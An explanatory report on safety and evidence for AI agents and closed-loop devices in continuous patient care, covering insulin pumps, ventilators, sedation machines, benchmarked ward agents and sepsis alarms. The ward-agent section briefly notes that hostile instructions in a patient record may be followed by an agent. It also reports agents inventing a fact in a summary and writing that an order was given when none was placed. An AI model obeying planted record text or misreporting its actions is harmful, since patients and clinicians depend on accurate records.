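# AI agents in continuous patient care at home, in palliative care and in hospital: what safety and assurance would require

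## What continuous care involves and how much of it machines do now

In continuous care, someone is responsible for a patient at every hour, including nights and shift changes. Hospitals provide it on wards, in intensive care and in the operating theatre. Hospices provide it for people who are dying, and families and visiting nurses provide it at home, where the responsible person is often asleep or miles away. Machines already do parts of this work. Monitors measure blood oxygen, pumps deliver drugs at set rates, and programs draft notes. Researchers and companies now want to give more of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps. It gives advice and also takes actions, such as changing a dose or placing an order.

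Staff shortages are one reason for the interest in using AI agents for continuous care. *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?* (Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent shortages of nurses while patients grow older and their needs more complex. Another reason is safety. Writing for the National Academy of Medicine in July 2026, Austad, Fontaine and colleagues observe that a quarter-century of effort has done little to lower the overall rate at which health care harms patients. How much an agent could help depends on what the work consists of and which parts a machine can do without a person watching.

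### The parts of the work

A nurse on a surgical ward observes the patient's breathing, colour, pain and urine output, and interprets what they mean for that person, since a pulse of 110 can come from fever, bleeding or a bad dream. The nurse then decides whether to act and gives any physical care needed, such as giving a drug, turning the patient or changing a dressing, while comforting the patient throughout. The nurse also records what happened, hands the patient over to the next shift, and calls for help when the patient needs something a nurse isn't able or allowed to do.

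Hospital nurses spend much of their time on work other than direct care. Ivziku and colleagues followed nurses through their shifts in 13 units of five Italian teaching hospitals and found that 45% of the recorded time went to direct care and 24% to indirect care, which is work done for patients away from the bedside. Organisational tasks and activities unrelated to patients took up the rest. An American study of 767 nurses, which they cite, put direct care at 19% and documentation at 35%. Part of the difference comes from how the observers defined direct care. The Italian study also covered only weekday mornings and afternoons. *Strategic Optimization of Nurse-Patient Ratios Across Units and Shifts* reports timings that include nights, from nine units of a teaching hospital. Documentation and other indirect work filled a large share of every shift there, especially the night shift. Software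 that took over all the documentation would save nurses many hours but would not provide any direct care.

### Why a whole day differs from a consultation

In a consultation, which lasts minutes, the patient is awake and can answer questions, and the patient, a pharmacist or a second doctor can usually query the advice before it takes effect. Continuous care offers few such chances, and it exposes the patient to the carer's mistakes for far longer. A system that reviewed a patient every five minutes and got one decision in a thousand wrong would make 288 decisions a day. It would err about twice a week for each patient, or about seven times a day on a ward of 25 beds. Most of those errors might be harmless, but nobody would be there to identify the harmful ones.

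Deterioration also tends to be slow, and it happens between checks. Ward staff usually measure vital signs every four to eight hours, whereas monitoring in the operating theatre is constant, according to a trial protocol, *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*. The protocol also cites a finding that 59.4% of patients whose heart or breathing stopped had at least one abnormal vital sign in the preceding four hours. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that used monitors whose readings the staff could not see. Nurses checking every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour.

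Continuous monitoring helps patients only if someone responds to what it detects. *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards* cites a British study of 2,010 hospital deaths in which failure to recognise deterioration, or to act on it, was the most common reason for harm. Khanna and colleagues tested continuous monitoring on two wards of an American hospital. Nurses on each ward alternated, about every four weeks, between seeing continuous readings with alerts and relying on the usual rounds. Among 798 higher-risk patients, the median time with low oxygen over 48 hours was 70.8 minutes with continuous monitoring and 103.5 minutes without it. Time with low blood pressure or a racing heart was not significantly lower. There were fewer deaths (4 against 7) and transfers to intensive care (21 against 31) with continuous monitoring, but the trial was far too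 small to show whether these differences were due to chance.

Information gets lost at handover between shifts, but handover also means that a second person looks at the patient afresh. A system that runs continuously has no such second look unless its designers build one in.

### Four kinds of system

Language-based agents are programs built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, describes an agent that retrieves further evidence, runs a clinical calculator or a specialised model, and revises its approach as results come back. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, distinguish agents from earlier medical software by their ability to make changes in other programs. If an agent places medication orders from a transcript, a transcription error that would previously have left a flawed note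 can lead to an order for the wrong drug before any clinician has looked.

Closed-loop devices measure the patient, compute a treatment, deliver it and measure again. A familiar example is automated insulin delivery for diabetes, which runs through the night with no clinician present but controls only blood glucose.

Surgical robots hold and move instruments. Most reproduce or steady a surgeon's movements, although research robots such as SRT-H have carried out steps of a gallbladder removal on pig organs by themselves. Care robots help with lifting and fetching, give reminders or provide company, mostly in homes and care homes.

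These kinds can merge. SUFIA, a prototype that Xu and colleagues list, uses a language model to turn a surgeon's spoken commands into movements of a surgical robot. In its first physical trials, it lifted a needle every time and succeeded in half its attempts to hand the needle over.

### Levels of autonomy

A system's level of autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels for medical robots, which then had no agreed scale like the one for road vehicles.

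| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The machine follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled surgical robot |
| 1: robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control while the machine guides or steadies | A surgical robot that holds the instrument within set boundaries |
| 2: task autonomy | The person starts a task, the machine performs it, and the person watches and can intervene | Stitching along a line that the surgeon has marked |
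| 3: conditional autonomy | The machine proposes a plan, a person chooses or approves it, and the machine works without close oversight | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
| 4: high autonomy | The machine makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | No device; Yang and colleagues liken it to a trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
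| 5: full autonomy | The machine needs no person | None; Yang and colleagues called it science fiction |

Most machines in use are at the low levels of autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, up to December 2023. It placed 42 of them at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Of the three at level 3, one mills bone for joint implants, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. The paper's scale has no level 0, so level 1 includes robots that the surgeon controls entirely. In most cases autonomy did not depend on AI, since manufacturers had reported machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49.

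Researchers apply the scale differently. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper on the operating rooms of the future, puts bone-milling robots and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4, because the machine cuts tissue unaided once the surgeon has approved the plan. That looks too high under Yang and colleagues' wording, because their level 4 requires the machine to make medical decisions, and a robot that mills to an approved plan makes none after the approval.

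The scale fits continuous care only loosely. An operation has an end, and the supervising doctor is normally in the room, whereas someone supervising care at night may be responsible for thirty patients or be at home in bed. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that level 3 poses very different problems for a home-assistive robot than for a surgical one. Lee and colleagues add that the risk depends on the procedure, which means that a low level does not guarantee a low risk.

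### A drowsy patient at 3 a.m.

Four more terms are easiest to explain with a case. A 72-year-old woman is spending her first night on a ward after a hip operation, and a pump is giving her an opioid for pain. At 3 a.m. she is drowsy. Drowsiness is welcome at that hour, but it is also an early sign that the opioid is suppressing her breathing.

Staff often cannot tell which patients on opioids have disturbed breathing. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence regarding patterns of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression* (Weingarten, Deljou and Sprung, 2024) reviews a multinational study in which monitors hidden from staff recorded disturbed breathing in 614 of 1,335 ward patients on opioids. Staff recognised it in seven. The usual check can hide the problem because it often wakes the patient, who then breathes normally for a while. In a simulation, nurses woke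 the patient in 96% of assessments. Extra oxygen also hides the problem, by keeping the finger probe's oxygen reading up while the pauses in breathing continue. These episodes are most common in the early morning, though most are brief and pass without treatment. The rare emergencies that need an antidote occur mostly in the afternoon and evening after surgery.

A *hazard* is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is that the pump is still running after her breathing has slowed, and her drowsiness is only a sign of it.

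Now suppose an AI agent controls the pump. Its *operating limits* are the patients, tasks, doses and conditions within which it may act alone. The hospital might allow it to lower or stop the infusion but never to exceed the rate the anaesthetist set. The hospital might also exclude patients with sleep apnoea and require a working breathing sensor. If the woman turns over and the sensor slips off, the agent is outside its limits even though her condition hasn't changed.

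*Escalation* means passing the case to a human clinician. On the wards that Khanna and colleagues studied, an alert went to the phone of the patient's own nurse, then to other nurses on the floor if nobody answered, and then to the unit manager. It is hard to choose when to send an alert. Weingarten and colleagues report a calculation from the records of 6,130 patients. An alarm that sounded as soon as oxygen saturation dropped below 88% would have gone off 148 times per patient per day, while one that sounded only after 15 seconds below 80% would have gone off 2.5 times. Nurses stop trusting alarms that go off as often as the first. At a hospital that adopted a late alarm, with a 30-second delay, emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and Weingarten and colleagues still regard the safety of late alarms as unproven.

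*Fallback* keeps the patient safe when the system stops, fails or goes outside its operating limits. For the woman on the ward, it could be a pump that automatically drops to a low fixed rate and a nurse who takes over. Stopping the drug completely would protect her breathing but might leave her in severe pain by morning. At home, the same plan needs somebody who can get there in time.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

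Machines contribute most to observing and recording. The wrist monitor in Khanna and colleagues' trial took readings every 15 seconds, which no nurse could do, and several of the 29 agents that Xu and colleagues list listen to a consultation and write it up. Machines call for help only by sending alerts. They interpret, decide and act on the body mainly in narrowly defined tasks, such as giving insulin. None of the 29 agents comforts a patient at the bedside or takes responsibility for one through a night. Many deal with billing, scheduling, insurance approvals and drug discovery.

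There is little evidence for agents even in the tasks they are designed for. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short narrative review from November 2026, finds promising uses in diagnostic support, workflow, communication with patients and summarising research. However, most of the evidence consists of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks. There is little prospective evaluation in routine care, meaning tests planned in advance and then run on real patients as they come. The review has a single author and does not claim to be exhaustive, but Xu and colleagues' grading of 29 agents supports its conclusion. Twenty of the agents had no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine had only early tests, many of them on benchmarks or in simulation. None had prospective evidence of an effect on care. The search for agents ended in October 2025, so it misses later work.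 *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a systematic review of 58 sources, found that only 12 evaluated systems with agent features such as planning or tool use.

No AI agent appears to be authorised in the United States to care for patients full-time, even with a clinician as backup. In September 2026 ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research, announced the teams for its ADVOCATE programme and said the goal was the world's first FDA-authorised clinical agent on duty around the clock. ARPA-H has reason to stress novelty as the funder, but the head of the FDA's digital health centre endorsed the programme in the same announcement and would presumably know of an earlier case. The announcement does not show what regulators in other countries have authorised. The planned agent would also hand cases to the human care team when needed, so even this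 goal does not include full-time care without a clinician.

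## Devices that measure the patient and adjust treatment themselves

Many people with diabetes already use a closed-loop device while they sleep. Closed-loop ventilators and sedation machines have had more mixed results.

### One cycle of an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must supply it themselves. Several hours without it can make them dangerously ill, and an overdose can leave them unconscious. An automated insulin delivery system takes over much of the dosing. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes. A program forecasts where glucose is heading and computes a dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube under the skin. The next reading shows how glucose has changed, and the cycle repeats. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still enters meals by hand, because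 food raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it.

A simple rule shows how such a program can arrive at a dose. Commercial programs are more elaborate, but they have to deal with the same quantities:

x = g × [(p − w) / S − I], where x is never below 0 or above I_max − I

Here x is the correction dose, which the pump adds to a steady background supply. The glucose forecast for 30 minutes ahead is p, the target is w, and S is how far one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose. I is the extra insulin that the pump has delivered but has not yet taken effect, and I_max is its cap. The program gives only a fraction, g, of the remaining need in each cycle. If p is below 70 mg/dL, the pump stops the background supply as well.

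Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL, one unit lowers glucose by 40, g is a quarter and the cap is 3 units. After dinner the sensor reads 220, up 30 in the last 15 minutes. At that rate glucose will reach 280 in half an hour. Bringing 280 down to 120 takes 160/40 = 4 units, but 2.8 units from earlier doses have yet to act. That leaves 1.2 units, and a quarter of it is 0.3. The 2.8 units leave only 0.2 under the cap, so the pump delivers 0.2. A program that ignored the earlier insulin and had no cap would deliver a full unit, then another unit five minutes later, long before the first had taken effect.

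Three hours later the reading is 95 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. The forecast is 65 mg/dL, so the pump stops delivering insulin. It has to respond to the forecast while glucose is still normal because it can't remove insulin that is already under the skin.

### Trials in people living at home

Some of the clearest evidence comes from very young children, who can't manage their own dosing. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of randomised trials, describes one that Wadwa and colleagues published in 2023. For 13 weeks, 102 children aged two to five were assigned to either a hybrid automated insulin delivery system or their usual pump or injections. The share of the day spent in the target range (normally 70 to 180 mg/dL) rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the system, and from 54.9% to 55.9% without it. The adjusted difference was about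 three hours a day. Both groups wore glucose sensors, so the gain came from the dosing rather than better information, although some children also switched from injections to a pump.

*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* covered a much wider age range, from 2 to 80, at 32 centres over six months. The device group used older pumps, the MiniMed 670G and 770G. Among 110 people with poorly controlled diabetes, HbA1c (a blood measure of average glucose over about three months) fell by 0.7 percentage points more with the device. Among 142 people with better control, the share of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 4.8 percentage points lower with the device, a difference of more than an hour a day. Some people in the injection group had no continuous glucose sensor, so part of the benefit may be due to the sensor alone.

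Adults with type 2 diabetes, who usually still make some insulin, also benefit. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found that automated delivery increased the share of time glucose stayed in the target range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

The trials are much less informative about severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help. In the six-month trial, the rate on the device was 1.82 per 100 patient-years, or about one episode among 129 people. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents*, a 2026 review, reports that in a trial of another system, the iLet, 3 of 112 young people on the device had a severe low, against 1 of 53 on standard care. With so few events, nobody can tell from these trials whether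 the devices make severe lows rarer or more common. The review also reports that in several studies glucose control improved most at night, when there are no meals to enter and the wearer is least able to help.

Fully automated systems, which don't require the wearer to announce meals, have been tested only in small trials. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a narrative review, describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis. Their blood glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with conventional treatment. One person had severe low blood glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm was not running.

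### Ventilators in intensive care

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of patients who can't breathe adequately for themselves. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on Hamilton Medical's ventilators, adjusts the size and rate of breaths, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It bases these adjustments on airway pressures, oxygen readings from a finger probe, and the carbon dioxide in exhaled air. In the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, staff limit the mode by setting a range for oxygen and for pressure. They also compare exhaled carbon dioxide with the level in a blood sample, and shift the ventilator's target if the two differ by 5 mm Hg or more.

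The largest test so far is the ACTiVE trial, reported in *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige et al., 2026). The analysis covered 1,201 patients from seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Half received the automated mode, INTELLiVENT-ASV, within an hour or so of going on a ventilator, and staff adjusted the settings for the rest by protocol. The main measure was the number of days, out of 28, that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with the automated mode and 16.3 with staff control, and the difference was not statistically significant.

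The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a critical care website, reports that patients in the automated group spent a median of 96% of their hours in that mode, so staff switching it off can't explain the result. The quality of ventilation was better with automation, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that comparison. Severe lack of oxygen was also less common (16.0% against 21.1%), but this difference did not hold after correction for the number of comparisons. Deaths within 28 days were almost equal, at 37.2% and 36.5%.

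The trial shows that a machine could make most of the adjustments in well-staffed units without a detectable difference in how patients fared. The Bottom Line's conclusion that the trial "establishes safety" is too strong, because the uncertainty range for deaths runs from a 14% lower to a 25% higher risk with automation. Intensive care staff were also close by throughout, and the trial excluded patients whose oxygen readings were unreliable. The trial also shows that better control of the measured numbers need not make patients recover sooner. This matters for the insulin trials too, because most of them measured glucose and were too short to measure its long-term effects.

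### SEDASYS and the market for automatic sedation

SEDASYS, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, gave the sedative propofol to patients having a camera examination of the bowel or stomach. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), it monitored oxygen saturation, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and responsiveness. It tested responsiveness by sounding a tone or vibrating a handset, and the patient had to squeeze the handset in response.

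The clinician chose the propofol dose rate, and the machine could reduce or stop the drug but never raise the rate by itself. It also capped the starting rate and blocked any increase within three minutes of the last. When oxygen saturation fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The designers had automated the response only to signs that usually mean too much sedative. The machine took no such action for low blood pressure, because the cause might be a fainting reflex, for which less propofol could be the wrong treatment.

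The FDA rejected the machine in 2010, against the recommendation of its advisory panel. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Its objections included a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. The FDA approved the machine in 2013 for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease.

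Ethicon withdrew SEDASYS in March 2016 and denied that safety was the reason. Gapinski (2016) reported in a surgical magazine that one hospital had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it. The machine cost $150 to $200 per case, against at least $600 for an anaesthesia professional, but a clinic could still lose money by using it, because insurers paid the professional separately while the machine came out of the clinic's fixed fee for the procedure. The FDA also required an anaesthesia professional to be on call, without making clear whether that meant in the room or in the building, and clinics worried about liability. Any later device that replaces a professional's time would face the same problems, even if it worked well.

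### How closed loops fail

The international standard for these devices, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), includes a diagram that helps classify their failures. It has separate symbols for the patient's true state and the sensor's reading, and for the dose the program orders and the dose the patient receives. Many failures are a mismatch within one of these pairs.

The clearest example is a wrong sensor reading. If glucose is steady at 120 but the sensor reads 220, the rule above calculates that the wearer needs 2.5 units. Over several cycles, that much insulin could lower the wearer's true glucose to 20, which can be fatal. The 3-unit cap wouldn't prevent this, because an amount of insulin that is safe at 280 is not safe at 120. The device therefore has to detect bad readings as well as limit doses. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop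 Control Technology* (2023) warns that a sensor accurate enough for a stand-alone monitor may not be accurate enough for a loop. For instance, finger probes for oxygen can be less accurate at low saturations, where errors matter most. In closed-loop anaesthesia, other drugs and electrical surgical tools can distort the brain-wave signal that a device may use to judge how deeply unconscious the patient is.

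Sensor delay has a similar effect. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the reading is ten minutes behind, the true level is 65 when the display shows 85. A forecast can correct for the delay while the fall is steady, but not if the wearer has just started running.

When a line is blocked, the patient receives less of the drug than the program ordered. An insulin program counts doses that never arrived, so it holds back further insulin while glucose climbs. Clearing the blockage can then release a small burst of the drug. In tests of SEDASYS's pump, the burst was up to 0.18 mL, or 1.8 mg of propofol, which is little for an adult.

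Software can be wrong even when it runs exactly as written. The FDA gives the example of a dosing table from a clinical study in which staff adjusted an infusion once an hour. A program that applies the same table more often could raise the dose several times before the first increase has taken effect. IEC cautions that classical software validation methods can be insufficient for these controllers because they may not cover every clinical condition.

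Users cause failures too. If a wearer injects insulin with a pen and doesn't enter it, the program underestimates the insulin in the body and adds more. The FDA recommends that, before returning to automatic mode, a device prompt the user to report any treatment they have given. Users can also cause failures unrelated to dosing. In May 2015 Ethicon recalled SEDASYS because cleaning methods outside its instructions had degraded the plastic of the control unit. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*, an entry in an investigative journalists' database, lists the recall as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category. A safety review of the control program alone would have missed this problem.

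A loop can also harm a patient when every part of it works. Suppose a patient's lungs are getting worse and the ventilator keeps raising the oxygen. The saturation stays at 94%, so no alarm sounds until the ventilator is delivering as much oxygen as it can. Without the loop, falling saturation or the need to change a setting would have alerted a nurse hours earlier. The FDA identifies this risk and recommends that devices display how much treatment they are giving and have given, with alarms where necessary. This may be the most important of the failures for continuous care, because it becomes more serious as automation improves.

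### What the standard and the FDA's guidance ask for

The standard, IEC 60601-1-10, dates from 2007, with amendments in 2013 and 2020. It sets requirements for how manufacturers analyse, design and test a closed-loop controller, and it covers alarms, instructions for use and the logging of the loop's variables. Manufacturers must also identify the disturbances that matter, even though they usually can't know their size in advance. The first edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), defines disturbances as outside influences on the loop that the controller mostly can't predict, such as a meal in the case of an insulin pump.

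The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it is more specific about what a manufacturer should submit before sale:

- The patients and places the device is for, and how its method differs from current care.
- Conditions that must hold before automatic treatment starts, and the information the user receives when it ends.
- Limits on the dose, on how fast it can change, and on the total, including any drug that has not yet acted.
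- A fallback for faults, with tests showing that users can take over in the time available.
- Logs detailed enough for investigators to find the cause of a failure.
- Tests under the worst conditions that the manufacturer can foresee, on computer models, animals or patients as the risk requires.

An infusion pump that loses its sensor might sound an alarm and continue at a preset rate, but this fallback depends on someone hearing the alarm.

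Both documents cover AI only in part. The standard applies to many types of controller, including neural networks. The FDA asks manufacturers of controllers that use machine learning to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients. But it says its guidance isn't meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and it advises manufacturers to discuss those designs with the agency. The guidance also gives no specific advice on clinical trials, because the devices differ so much.

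### How far the precedent reaches

Automated insulin delivery works because glucose readings alone give the program most of the information it needs, a given dose of insulin has a roughly known effect, and stopping the pump for a while is usually safe. In type 1 diabetes, however, the pump can stay off only for a limited time. Other closed-loop devices don't fully meet these conditions. A ventilator can't simply stop, so INTELLiVENT-ASV returns to the previous level of support when a patient struggles during automatic weaning.

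Most nursing meets none of the conditions. No sensor measures whether the woman with the new hip is comfortable or why she is drowsy, and a program cannot calculate a dose of turning her in bed or reassuring her. There may also be no safe state. Stopping an opioid infusion at the end of life, for example, brings back the pain. The FDA recognises part of the problem, asking manufacturers to say whether clinicians now rely on a full assessment of the patient where the device would use a single measurement.

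A hospital could try to cover more of the work by adding loops, but loops on the same patient interact. The FDA's example is a device that controls both the depth of anaesthesia and blood pressure. Anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so each time one loop deepens the anaesthesia, the other has to give more of a drug that raises the pressure. Two loops have one pairwise interaction to test and five have ten, not counting interactions among three or more. An AI agent that ran a whole night's treatment would face all these interactions, as well as the many tasks that no loop covers.

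## Software agents on hospital wards

A closed-loop device works from a few measurements, whereas an agent built on a language model can work from the patient's whole record, including notes, test results, drug charts and orders, and write to it. This lets the agent attempt ward tasks that no closed-loop device handles, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a pump's.

### One task, step by step

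Suppose the woman with the new hip is on her second evening in hospital. At 6.30 p.m., half an hour before the shift changes, her nurse gives an agent the routine job of checking her potassium and replacing it if it is low, looking for signs that she is getting worse, and drafting the handover for the night nurse.

The agent begins by requesting data, usually in a standard format called FHIR, and receives only what it requests. If it asks for potassium results but not kidney tests, it won't find out that the patient's kidneys are failing, which would make extra potassium dangerous. The data may also be missing. If nobody has measured her potassium since yesterday morning, the agent should report that there is no recent result instead of using the old one. It might also open the record of another patient with a similar name. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) cites a rule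 that staff use at least two patient identifiers, set by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. An agent would need to make the same check every time it opened a record or placed an order. Text in a record can also contain hostile instructions, which an agent may follow as if its user had given them.

Next the agent summarizes what it has read, and it can invent a fact or leave one out. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on realistic patient records, includes an example of an invented fact. Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a certain type of stomach-acid drug when the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. A nurse who knows the patient may notice a false statement when reading the summary. But if the summary omits the pauses in the woman's breathing the night before, the night nurse has no reason to look for them.

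The agent then looks for deterioration. The woman's pulse has risen from 84 to 104 since noon and her temperature is 37.9°C, which could mean pain, bleeding or an infection. The agent may call for help too late if it waits for clearer signs, but nurses will stop responding if it calls at every change of this size.

Her potassium is 3.1, and the ward's rule is to give 10 units of potassium for every 0.1 that the result falls below 3.5, so she needs 40. The calculation is easy, but the agent also has to check that nobody has already ordered the dose, and then place the order. Liu and colleagues compared the failures of the two best models in their test and found that both often wrote the right action in a note without creating the order. The night nurse would then read that the woman was getting potassium when none had been ordered.

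The handover comes last and can contain every earlier mistake. The night nurse hasn't seen the patient all day, so these mistakes are hard for them to spot. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes a union survey in which many nurses disagreed with AI-generated handovers and risk assessments. The union opposes the technology, and the nurses' disagreement doesn't show that the software was wrong. A better study would check handovers by nurses and by software against the full record and count what each left out.

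### Answering questions and acting on the record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models can find information in a patient's record and whether they can act on it, using a simulated record system built from the de-identified data of 100 patients. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks, half of them questions and half actions such as the potassium order above. Of the 12 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 70%, but it got 85% of the questions right and only 54% of the actions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on actions (71%) than on questions (53%). A good score on medical questions is therefore weak evidence of how safely a model will place orders.

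Those results date from early 2025, and later models do far better on this test. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, covers a second version, on which GPT-4.1's score rose from 91% to 98% after the developers added a memory that stores an instruction after each failure. But the 300 tasks follow only ten patterns, so a lesson from one failure probably helps with many similar tasks, whereas patients on a ward vary much more. The original tasks were also short, with at most eight rounds of requests, and the test checked the content of each order without carrying it out.

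PhysicianBench is harder, with 100 tasks drawn from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The tasks take an average of 27 calls to the record system, and the test then checks whether the system contains the right orders. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%.

An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, and tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If the checkpoints were independent and equally hard, a 46% success rate would mean passing about 89% of them (0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46). An agent that passes almost nine checkpoints in ten can therefore still fail more than half its tasks, and a night of care has many more steps than one of these tasks.

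The results also varied from run to run. GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks in all three of its attempts and about 43% in none. It completed the rest in only one or two attempts, although the patient and instructions were the same each time. A hospital that tested such an agent once on each kind of task would overestimate its reliability on some of those tasks.

About half the failed checkpoints, averaged across the models, concerned clinical reasoning. The two leading models seldom reached a wrong conclusion, but more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. A doctor reviewing the work could add the missing item, so the scores may understate how useful these agents are as assistants. The scores are more worrying for an agent acting alone, because nobody would add what it left out. The tests did not cover ward care, and models released since the spring of 2026 may score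 higher.

### How harmful the advice could be

A failed checkpoint may not matter to a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tried to measure potential harm directly in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which they have since updated with 2026 models. They took 100 cases from doctors' requests for specialist advice at Stanford and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. Three doctors rated each one for the harm that doing or not doing it could cause. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

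The main analysis covered 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

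Wu and colleagues found that every system did better than doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing is a reasonable comparison for someone who will wait months for a specialist, but a poor one for a ward patient, who already has nurses and doctors.

The severe-harm figures need some caution because no patient followed the advice, and the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. The cases were mostly puzzling but not urgent. Omissions could matter more on a ward, where a missed test may have consequences within hours, but the study can't show that.

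The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the doctors who had it often left out the model's good suggestions and scored below many of the AI systems working alone. They lost much of the benefit by ignoring correct output, whereas discussions of human oversight usually stress automation bias, people's tendency to accept output they should have questioned. A hospital can't assume that a doctor working with a model will combine the strengths of both.

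Having a second model check the first model's advice, an early form of supervisory software, reduced potential harm with some combinations of models. The benefit depended on a strong model doing the final review, and choosing the wrong models or the wrong order could make the advice worse.

### Sepsis alarms and the arithmetic behind them

For years, hospitals have used software that monitors patients for deterioration. One common example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, whose record system many American hospitals use. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold.

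Researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent check of the model in 2021. About 7% of the patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 33% of those patients (its sensitivity) and raised no alarm for 83% of the others (its specificity). For 1,000 patients, that works out as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alarm | 47 | 772 | 819 |
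| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alarms are true, or about 13%. Staff would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, and they would get no alarm for 47 of the 70 who had it. The general formula, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, is:

share of alarms that are true = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

Most patients don't have sepsis, so the number of false alarms depends mainly on specificity. Doubling the sensitivity to 66% would raise the share of true alarms to only 23%. Raising the specificity to 95% instead would raise it to 33%, although the model would still miss two-thirds of the cases. The share also depends on how common sepsis is. On a ward where 2% of patients develop it, fewer than one in 25 of the original model's alarms would be true. A hospital therefore can't rely on the share measured at another hospital, even if the software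 is identical.

Later evaluations found the model substantially less accurate than Epic had marketed it to be, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model. It has also released a second version, which it claims performs better. That claim also needs an independent check, which hospitals could ask for this time before they adopt the software.

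Nurses bear most of the burden of false alarms. The IBJ news article *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that some alerts flagged a bowel movement as an emergency. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento, told the outlet there were so many false alarms that it was hard to know which alerts were accurate.

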